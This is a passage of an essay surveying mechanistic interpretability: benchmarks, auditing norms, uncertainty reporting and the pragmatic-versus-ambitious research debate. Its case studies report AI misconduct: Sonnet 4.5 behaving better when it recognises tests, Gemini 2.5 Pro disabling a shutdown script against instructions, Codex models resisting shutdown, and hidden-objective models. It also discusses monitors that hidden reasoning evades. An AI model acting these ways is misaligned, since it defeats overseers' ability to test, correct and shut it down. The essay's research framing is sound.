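Once researchers compete on a benchmark, they may improve their scores without improving their explanations. Mueller and colleagues keep part of their test data private, and entrants must upload their circuits or features for scoring. For indirect object identification, the private sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, which makes it harder to tune a method to particular examples. Mueller and colleagues also included two unfamiliar tasks because they worry that researchers who keep studying the same tasks will make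 progress only on those.

A private test set doesn't help if the metric rewards the wrong thing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents by a more elaborate procedure than usual, improved their reconstructions by using the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. This can happen without anyone cheating, because training finds whatever raises the score. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on interpretability, probing and editing, which suggests that some SAEBench-style measures are also too easy to satisfy.

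Planted answers are the best protection against misleading scores, because researchers can use them to check whether a higher score reflects a better explanation. But their realism is limited, so it is sensible to require a method to do well on both benchmarks with planted answers and more realistic ones. MIB does this to a small extent by including one planted circuit.

### Who uses which benchmark

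Researchers have started to build on each other's benchmarks. InterpBench reuses Tracr, MIB follows InterpBench's approach for its planted circuit, and both MIB and SAEBench include RAVEL. SAEBench has gained a new probing test since publication. But results on shared data aren't always comparable. On RAVEL, MIB reports the share of correct swaps, while SAEBench averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for preserving other facts.

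Much of this activity comes from a small group of people. David Chanin co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both InterpBench and SynthSAEBench. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, two organisers of the BlackboxNLP shared task, co-wrote MIB and also worked on Nikankin and colleagues' entry. Mondorf's and Hirlimann's teams shared eight members. Neither of those teams nor Brunello's included any of MIB's authors, which shows that outsiders can use the benchmark. But four entries from such overlapping groups fall well short of general adoption. MIB's leaderboard remains open to new entries.

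There is also no accepted standard for combining the evidence. Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, and they propose a framework with five dimensions for judging an interpretability claim. They cite recent calls for claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. Benchmarks like MIB can't meet that demand alone, because they compare methods by average performance on chosen tasks. Researchers who use the top-ranked method to find a circuit for a new behaviour still have to show that the circuit is right.

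## Norms for reporting and auditing results

Readers can check an interpretability finding only if the researchers disclose enough about their work. In 2026, Lan and colleagues wrote that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader first needs the hypothesis, stated so that it could turn out to be false. "This direction represents honesty" isn't enough, because the label depends on which texts the researchers compared. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest texts are also the more formal ones, "formality" fits the direction equally well. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the direction on texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest.

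Readers also need the data behind an interpretation of a neuron, because the interpretation can depend on the dataset. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, and found that the sentences that activated a neuron most could share one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another.

How inputs are corrupted can also change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. Different strengths produced different circuits, so readers can't repeat the experiment unless they know how strong the noise was.

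Lan and colleagues use an invented audit to show how a metric can mislead. Researchers claim to have found the components that make a model mark descriptions of possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors approve the data and the corrupted prompts, and they reproduce the main plots. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". If the logits are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 3 for an irrelevant word, "urgent" has a probability of 11%. A patch that lowers the irrelevant word's logit to 0 raises that probability to 42%, but "non-urgent" is still equally likely. Reproducing the plots couldn't reveal this problem because it used the same metric.

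Code matters because minor settings can change a circuit almost completely. Méloux and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method twice on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a span of years with a later year. Between runs, they changed how the method combined scores and which activations it used as replacements. One circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, and the reported overlap implies they shared only three. Their error rates were nearly the same (19% and 20%), so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

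Null baselines show what a method outputs when there is nothing to find. Two older results show why they are needed. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular saliency maps barely changed, so those maps revealed little about what the classifiers had learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activations. Flexible probes did well by memorising each word's label, so high accuracy on a real property means little unless the same probe does much worse on arbitrary labels. These results don't apply to every saliency method or probe, but Lan and colleagues still cite the first in their rule on sanity checks.

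Finally, readers need the negative cases, including how many tests found nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They deliberately left out the usual correction for running many tests at once. If 1,000 regions have no connection to the photographs, a 5% threshold will still flag about 50 of them. Maxime Méloux, Giada Dirupo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive.

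Correcting for multiple tests should remove those weak correlations, but a probe on the same random network also beat chance, and the correction wouldn't address that. As with SAEs, it is more useful to compare a trained network with a random one than with chance.

### The auditing proposal

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan and colleagues, proposes a three-part system. Six of the seven authors list an affiliation with Martian, an interpretability company, which has an interest in customers trusting the field's results, though the platform they propose is open.

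Lan and colleagues want papers to be reviewed continuously. Peer review mostly ends when a paper is published, but useful criticism often appears later in forum comments, social media posts and private messages. For example, someone on LessWrong retested the circuit for indirect object identification with a stricter method called causal scrubbing, and found that it recovered only a fraction of the model's original logit difference. Readers of the original paper could easily miss that comment. The proposed platform would collect such comments, along with replications, failed experiments and unfinished results, and let others continue the work. Contributors would get public credit, because checking a small part of someone else's paper does little for a career.

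Another part is a set of community-written guidelines. Anyone could propose a rule, such as a test that every circuit paper should run, and others could post evidence for and against it on the same page. Professional auditors could then consult the page. The community could revise the rules at any time, as on Wikipedia, without waiting for an official new edition.

In the last part, each claim would link to the particular plot, experiment or assumption that supports it, whereas a citation usually points to a whole paper. If an experiment turned out to be flawed, the software would mark every claim that depends on it as doubtful and alert people who follow those claims. Lan and colleagues suggest that language models could extract the links and a system of probabilistic logic could estimate how credible each claim is, but they stress that people should make the final judgement. This is important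 because a calculated score can look more precise than the opinions it is based on.

Lan and colleagues also list common pitfalls and what an auditor should do about each. The table gives most of the general ones.

| Pitfall | What to check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the original examples but fails on others | Counterfactual inputs and data that the researchers held back |
| The researchers chose favourable examples | Random or complete samples, with the failures included |
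| No sanity checks | Random networks and shuffled labels |
| Correlation presented as causation | Ablation, patching or another intervention |
| Several explanations fit the evidence | Alternative hypotheses and a measure of uncertainty |
| Reliance on automatic descriptions of latents | Causal tests and random networks |
| SAE latents differ between training runs | Several runs with different seeds |
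| Other components compensate for an ablated one | Ablation of several components together |
| The result depends on the wording of prompts | Several templates, datasets and seeds |
| Researchers project human stories onto the model | Descriptions of causes and effects |

Most of these rules specify what an auditor should check but not what result is good enough. For instance, Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and the rule on training runs sets no threshold for whether that passes. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are high-level and expect more detailed ones to follow.

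They had not yet tested the platform or recruited users when they proposed it, and they planned to gauge interest through surveys and workshops. The main weakness is that the platform would depend on many people doing work that the proposal describes as poorly rewarded.

### MIAME as a precedent

The closest precedent that Lan and colleagues cite is MIAME, a standard biologists published in 2001 for reporting microarray studies. Under MIAME, researchers should provide the raw and processed data and describe the samples, experimental design, array and analysis steps, but they can choose which analysis to use. Interpretability researchers could adopt a similar standard, since those who disagree about the right ablation can still agree to state which one they used.

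Journals and public databases also supported MIAME, but disclosure was still patchy. In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat analyses from 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their data. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because data were missing. Someone therefore needs to check that authors follow a reporting norm.

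Lan and colleagues' other precedents serve different purposes. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++ is a set of programming rules for software in areas such as cars and aircraft. An auditing system for interpretability would have to combine something like GRADE's evidence ratings with MIAME's disclosure rules.

### Reporting uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation $e$ should predict the answers to questions about a network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. The expected error is

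$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, $\mu$ says how often each question comes up, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. If the questions are swaps of activations and each wrong prediction counts as 1, the accuracy is $1 - L_\mu(e)$.

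Researchers usually report this accuracy as a single number. If an explanation predicts 90 of 100 independent swaps correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 84% to 96%, so another explanation that scores 93% isn't clearly better. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to report such intervals, state which questions they chose, and compare the result with a null baseline. They also want researchers to report all the explanations when several fit equally well.

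The checks can take little compute, because researchers can shuffle labels, randomise one block of a network or rotate its activations without retraining anything. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a real result that beats all 20 just passes the usual 5% threshold. But passing is only weak evidence for an explanation, as the paper acknowledges, because a trained network can easily differ from a random one without working as the explanation says.

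Méloux, Portet and Peyrard applied the same approach to circuits. They resampled a dataset 100 times, ran a circuit-finding method on each version and compared the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, which is equivalent to sharing about 89%.

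The index gives trivial edges the same weight as important ones, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly. The experiments also covered only edge attribution patching and its variants. But part of the instability comes from the model's behaviour, not the method. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size.

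### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to match the wording of a claim to its evidence. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. A probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request is on the first rung, association, and supports the claim that refusal is "decodable" from a layer. Researchers who change the layer's activations and see more refusals reach the second rung, intervention, and can say that changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Claims on the third rung, counterfactuals, are about what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different.

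In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest stronger evidence than the method provides. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excused claims flagged only for conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They consider "47–54%" the robust result, but this range looks too narrow, because the share flagged varied from 34% to 66% when seven models classified the claims under identical conditions. They also warn that the figure measures the risk of misreading, not the share of findings that are wrong.

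They offer authors a checklist, which asks for:

- the exact quantity measured
- the rung of the evidence
- the rung of the claim
- whether the evidence is at least as strong as the claim
- the alternatives not ruled out
- the robustness tests
- the models and tasks to which the claim applies

The checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the pilot study's instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung. An author who trains a probe and writes that a layer encodes plurality would therefore pass the checklist, but the same sentence would have counted as two rungs too strong in the study. Authors can avoid this problem by writing "decodable" when that is all they mean.

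### Replications and actual use

Some groups are already checking results without a shared system. Second Look Research publishes open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, and it ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. Many of its most interesting results so far came from repeating experiments on newer or more capable models. Repeating an experiment this way tests whether a finding still holds, but a finding that fails on a new model may still have been right about the older one. The developers of NNsight, a software library for examining models, have been writing tutorials that replicate recent interpretability papers. In December 2025, a researcher used Llama 3.3 70B to make an open version of a model that Anthropic had trained with a hidden objective to test auditing methods.

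"Replication" has no fixed meaning. Lan and colleagues use it for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under different conditions. The US National Academies use the two words almost the other way round.

Individual practices seem to have spread further than complete proposals. Researchers have run SAEs and causal abstraction on random networks and compared SAEs across seeds. Nikankin and colleagues resampled data for the BlackboxNLP shared task, though to choose better edges rather than to report uncertainty. Lan and colleagues cite *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* in their list of pitfalls, which shows that the proposals influence each other, but there is little sign so far that other researchers follow any of them in full.

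### What official standards define

Official bodies have defined some broader terms. ISO/IEC (2025), a partnership of two international standards organisations, published technical specification TS 6254 on explainability and interpretability in September 2025. The specification describes ways to meet the explainability objectives of groups such as academia, industry and policymakers. Its scope covers AI systems' "behaviours, outputs and results" and doesn't mention features or circuits.

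The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, people should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The third principle resembles faithfulness, but it doesn't specify an ablation or a metric, so researchers can't use it to settle a dispute about a circuit.

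The official vocabulary can also mislead interpretability researchers. In NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, "explainability" refers to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and "interpretability" to what its outputs mean for their intended purpose. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, nearly reverses this, using "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular decision. A circuit is thus closer to explainability in NIST's sense and to interpretability in the Vector Institute's. The paper also notes that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability or report the results.

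### Objections to reporting standards

Researchers can disclose how they got their results before the field agrees on its concepts. Someone who doubts that circuits exist can still report the prompts, the ablation and the code. Some researchers may feel that the field is too young for standards, and this is a better reply to them than the one Lan and colleagues give, which is that early drafts would reveal disagreements and that the field will become harder to organise as it grows. ISO also uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, so publishing provisional guidance is normal practice.

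Methods may also change too quickly for rules to stay useful. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming habits outlive particular tools. This is plausible for rules about metrics and baselines, but less so for rules about a particular SAE design.

Standards could also discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues promise minimal rules that the community can remove, but not all their examples are minimal. One would require researchers to rerun published experiments with small changes, such as different starting weights. For a study of a large language model, this could mean training the model again, which few researchers can afford. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* more practically proposes exempting exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption works only if authors label such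 work clearly and don't later cite it as confirmation.

The risk that standards become checklists is harder to remove. The researchers in the heart-attack example would have passed a checklist that only required them to state their metric. An auditor would then have seen the metric, but would still have had to recognise that it was the wrong one. Lan and colleagues warn about this false sense of rigour and want their guidelines to be one consideration among many.

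### A checklist applied to one circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification is a good test, because other researchers have examined it so often.

| What to check | The circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Clear: 26 heads with stated roles find the repeated name and copy the other one |
| Data | Clear: sentences from templates, with a generator that others have reused |
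| Corruption | Clear: averages over sentences with three different names, though other choices change the score |
| Metric | Clear: logit difference, but the average hides large variation between prompts |
| Null baseline | Added later: Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random ones of the same size |
| Negative cases | Good: the authors reported that the circuit failed their hardest completeness test |
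| Stability | Unresolved: automatic methods find varying circuits for this task, but researchers assembled this one largely by hand |
| Code | Public |
| Wording | Mostly sound: the title promises "a circuit", which doesn't imply that it is the only one |
| Scope | One small model and one family of sentences |

Wang and colleagues do well on disclosure, which helped later researchers find the circuit's weaknesses. Their evidence shows that, on sentences from these templates, the 26 heads recover most of the model's average preference for the right name when averages replace the outputs of all other heads. This is narrower than the claim that these heads are how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. The result depends on using averages as the replacement, and it doesn't rule out other circuits that would do as well.

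## Whether the field should seek full understanding or practical use

Researchers who agree on how to test a circuit can still disagree about whether it was worth finding, because they have different goals for interpretability. Within about ten days in early December 2025, a Google DeepMind team argued publicly for practical usefulness, an OpenAI researcher for full understanding, and a university professor for curiosity.

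### Three goals

Some language models detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and their questions about it depend on their goals.

Someone who wants scientific understanding would ask how a model represents the idea of a test and why training produced that representation. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that the field should ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, whether or not the answers have a practical use. An explanation would succeed if it answered such a question and correctly predicted new observations, even if it didn't cover the whole network.

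Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a model so fully that people can be sure it contains no deception. Nanda describes this as one traditional hope in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. Success would mean that people could replace the network's own computations with their explanation without making the model perform worse. Someone who wants full reverse engineering for safety would look for every way the model can detect that it is being tested and everything it does with that information.

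Pragmatic interpretability aims for measurable usefulness. For example, a researcher might try to stop a model from behaving differently in tests. A method would succeed if it did this better than simpler alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt, even if nobody knew exactly why it worked. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

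One result can serve several goals, but when to stop depends on the goal. A pragmatic project could end once it finds a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, while an ambitious project, which seeks full understanding, could start from that vector.

### Google DeepMind's case for usefulness

Neel Nanda and his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from complete reverse engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda earlier in 2025, reported that Nanda already considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

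The team's argument has five main premises:

- Research should help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turn out well, and it should pay off within about ten years.
- Complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach.
- Partial understanding is enough to be useful.
- Recent models show worrying behaviours that researchers could previously only imagine, so they can now study them directly.
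- Researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their progress on objective tasks.

The team concludes that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one, but not that ambitious work should stop.

The main case study is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model by subtracting the difference between its activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user. The steered model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method used only a single pair of prompts, and SAEs, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better.

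The 8% rate may differ from how often the model would misbehave with real users, because the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely. Lindsey's team found other vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The rate therefore depends on which vector researchers use, and they need some understanding of what that vector does before they can interpret the rate.

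Another case study used no model internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. However, the organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

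The last case is the team's own SAE research. For the first half of 2024 they tried to improve how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few latents, but Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much from this. The team learned more by testing specific predictions. One was that probes built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this turned out to be mostly false. They still recommend SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. In one project they supervised, researchers studying hallucination found latents that seemed to indicate whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts or claim not to know the answer to an easy question.

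These cases also affect what counts as interpretability. In August 2025, the Stanford professor Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety. He gave the example of GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users, which people noticed from its behaviour and OpenAI fixed by changing training and the system prompt. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came soon afterwards and seems to be such a success. But Google DeepMind classifies it as a use of model internals rather than interpretability, because the aim was to control the model, not explain it. The shutdown study explained a behaviour without using internals. To include both kinds of work, the Google DeepMind team widened its scope from work that is mechanistic *and* interpretability to work that is either one.

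### Whether research should have to pay off soon

A commenter on the post objected that planning around impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and they might have given up if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

Bau made a similar argument at the NeurIPS workshop a few days later. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo improved the newly invented telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships with it. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw Jupiter's moons. A reader replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had been thinking about the great questions of astronomy for years. Bau agreed and edited his post.

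These stories show that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, because people remember Galileo and forget those who found nothing. As a more relevant example from interpretability, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues), a position paper from early 2026, cites induction heads as a direct influence on the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The researchers who described induction heads weren't trying to design a new architecture, but their discovery proved useful in about two years, well within the ten-year limit. It improved what models can do rather than their safety.

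The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. This is plausible but hard to check, and the team admits that it is hard to tell how many people work on reverse engineering. The team advises exploratory researchers to set a time limit in advance and then look for an objective test of what they have found. It aims for two weeks in its own work but says the best length varies.

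Lindsey's team works differently. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They only then thought of a practical test, which was whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. The Sonnet 4.5 work, the pragmatic camp's best example, also began with curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, rather than with an objective task. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting findings are easier to make. That may be right, but then the time limit is advice for researchers without those advantages rather than a general rule.

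### Whether usefulness metrics crowd out understanding

Google DeepMind wants researchers to choose a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making AGI go well, and a proxy task that tracks that step and that they can measure today. For instance, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task might be to stop Sonnet 4.5 from doing so. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star. Because the task is meant to check the research, the team distinguishes this approach from applied interpretability, which would treat a present-day use such as monitoring for misuse as the objective.

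*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when people use interpretability tools but judge success by a downstream metric, the metric gradually displaces the understanding that the tools were for. For example, if a probe improves the score, they have no reason to ask what it detects.

This could happen with a lie detector. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and in 90 of them the model writes in its reasoning that it should lie. A detector that looks only for such admissions catches 90%. If only 5 in every 100 lies in real use come with an admission, the same detector catches 5%. Nanda's team gives this kind of detector as an example of what can go wrong and tells researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy might diverge from the real goal. But researchers can notice the problem only if they know something about how the detector works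 or test it on lies of a different kind.

A proxy task can also measure understanding. In one study that the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The test was imperfect because the second group could find the answer with a good search of the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents. In another project, researchers noticed that a model trained to reason step by step differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it reconsiders its work. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's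 performance.

The charge therefore applies to tasks that a method can pass for the wrong reasons, not to all tasks. It also applies to the measures that ambitious researchers use. The tests on artificial data showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supported proxy tasks by quoting the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. Kuhn's remark supports neither side, because ambitious and pragmatic researchers disagree about which problems are acute.

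### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) a few days after the Google DeepMind post. He gives two reasons to seek full understanding and two reasons to think it is realistic.

Gao first argues that researchers can look inside a model to distinguish between explanations that its behaviour alone can't tell apart. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values, which gives them a little information at a time and can mislead them. A debugger shows them the program's whole state, so they may see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks researchers will need something like a debugger to find out whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

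In the shutdown study, reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt was enough, which makes it a counterexample to Gao's argument. But the model in that study openly disabled a script and explained why in its written reasoning. A scheming model might do neither, so Gao's argument still holds for the cases that worry him most.

His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expects that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. It also points out that much of what mechanistic interpretability produces doesn't carry over to new models. There is some evidence that knowledge of a small model can carry over, since researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in a weight-sparse model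 to predict a mistake that ordinary models of similar ability also made. But this doesn't show that such knowledge would hold for a different kind of AI.

Gao then argues that ambitious researchers can measure their progress. To test whether they understand a feature, they can write down when it should be active and use that description to predict its activations on new text. They then put the predicted values into the model and see how much worse it performs. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter.

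Gao sees this as room for improvement, while a pessimist could see it as evidence that the goal is out of reach. A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a method that nearly works from one that never will, so for now researchers depend on the weaker metrics. Gao adds that stricter metrics discourage publication, because nobody wants to publish a circuit that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

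The two sides disagree most directly about how to validate findings. Google DeepMind says that researchers should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks rather than by approximation error, and that they shouldn't validate a finding purely in interpretability's own terms. Gao's metrics do validate findings that way, because they measure how well an explanation matches the model. A close match matters to someone who wants a better monitor only if it improves the monitor, but it matters in itself to someone who wants to rule out hidden deception, because success on a task doesn't show that the explanation has left nothing out.

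### How much progress circuit sparsity represents

Gao compares an older circuit with newer ones as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and doesn't explain the feed-forward blocks. The circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao calls them orders of magnitude simpler and writes that people can often understand one fully in a day.

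The ratio of 1,664 to 6, nearly 300, exaggerates the improvement. The count for the earlier circuit includes all 64 channels of a head even if only a few matter, and the tasks are different. More importantly, the earlier circuit came from an existing model, while OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder. The fairer figure is a factor of about 16, from OpenAI's own paper, which compared sparse models with ordinary ones of equal ability. This is still a large improvement, and the new circuits also passed a slightly stricter ablation test.

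Gao also acknowledges that the test is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. So the results show that researchers can understand selected behaviours in small, specially trained models, but not that they can understand a whole model.

The next steps he suggests are still plans. One is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Another is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs, so that understanding the first helps explain the second. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao replies that researchers can still learn from a method too inefficient for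 large models what to look for in them.

### Whether full understanding is possible

Google DeepMind lists several obstacles. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, a model's other components compensate when researchers ablate one, and AI agents now produce long chains of thought and use tools, so researchers have to explain a process much more complicated than a single prediction.

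Potts answers a general version of this scepticism by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to expect that researchers can run any experiment they like on a network, but the resulting explanation may still be too long for a person to follow. Potts concedes that current approaches may not be sufficient.

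A commenter on Gao's post argued that if full understanding means one person can answer any question about a model, nobody can achieve it, because the model has absorbed too much detail about the world. Studying each question for a long time doesn't help, since a completely reliable answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Researchers can still seek answers that are better supported than before, but the commenter saw little difference between that and pragmatic interpretability.

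The objection is a good argument against expecting certainty, but the two aims still differ greatly in practice. Researchers who want better-supported answers about a whole model would choose different projects from those who want to fix one behaviour. Gao writes that full understanding might be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a bet that would bring very large benefits if it succeeded.

Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for betting on full understanding. Pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal inside the model, and developers then change the model until the signal goes away. The more they rely on the signal, the more they reward models that misbehave without producing it, which limits how useful the signal can be. Full understanding might be less limited because developers could find and correct the cause of the misbehavior. But the commenter said only that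 it may be more robust, and no one has shown that either approach holds up against a model that has learned to hide its reasoning. Using a signal only to compare finished models, instead of training against it, would slow the problem for both approaches.

### The Actionable Interpretability workshop

Researchers had discussed usefulness months before these posts, at the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the workshop aimed to get people talking about how interpretability insights could produce tangible improvements in AI. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough, even though actionability was the workshop's theme.

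At the closing panel, someone asked how interpretability researchers could make their work more interesting to fields that doubt its usefulness. By one attendee's account, a panellist answered that they didn't need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, but all the panellists then agreed that the matter was more nuanced, so the exchange reflects the mood in the room more than anyone's considered position.

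Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave the opening talk, which ICML lists as "Agentic Interpretability and Neologism". According to the attendee's summary, she described a space of what machines understand, M, and a space of what people understand, H. She said interpretability should help people understand the things that are in M but not in H. She said bringing a machine's representations closer to human concepts is better called controllability, and that AI alignment is the best-known example.

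Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to people, and taught them to grandmasters. Bau considers this kind of work, which expands what people know, the most important in the field, ahead of lie detection and pure science. By contrast, subtracting a vector to change how Sonnet 4.5 behaves is closer to controlling the model.

Kim's distinction differs from the one between ambitious and pragmatic research. The chess study is both scientifically interesting and useful to chess players, and it didn't require reverse-engineering AlphaZero completely. Kim proposes letting models help. *Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, starts from the observation that AI systems are getting better at explaining things and putting their thoughts into words.

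Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people wouldn't have made otherwise. They rate the work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Work on the circuit for indirect object identification rates low on both because it laid groundwork but didn't recommend an action, while Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 rates high on both. Orgad and colleagues also say a method that changes a model should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only other interpretability methods.

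They agree with Bau that exploratory work is valuable and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Unlike Nanda's team, they accept any practical benefit, including better performance. For people who worry that more capable AI is dangerous, a discovery that helps build a better architecture could count against the research.

### Where the division runs

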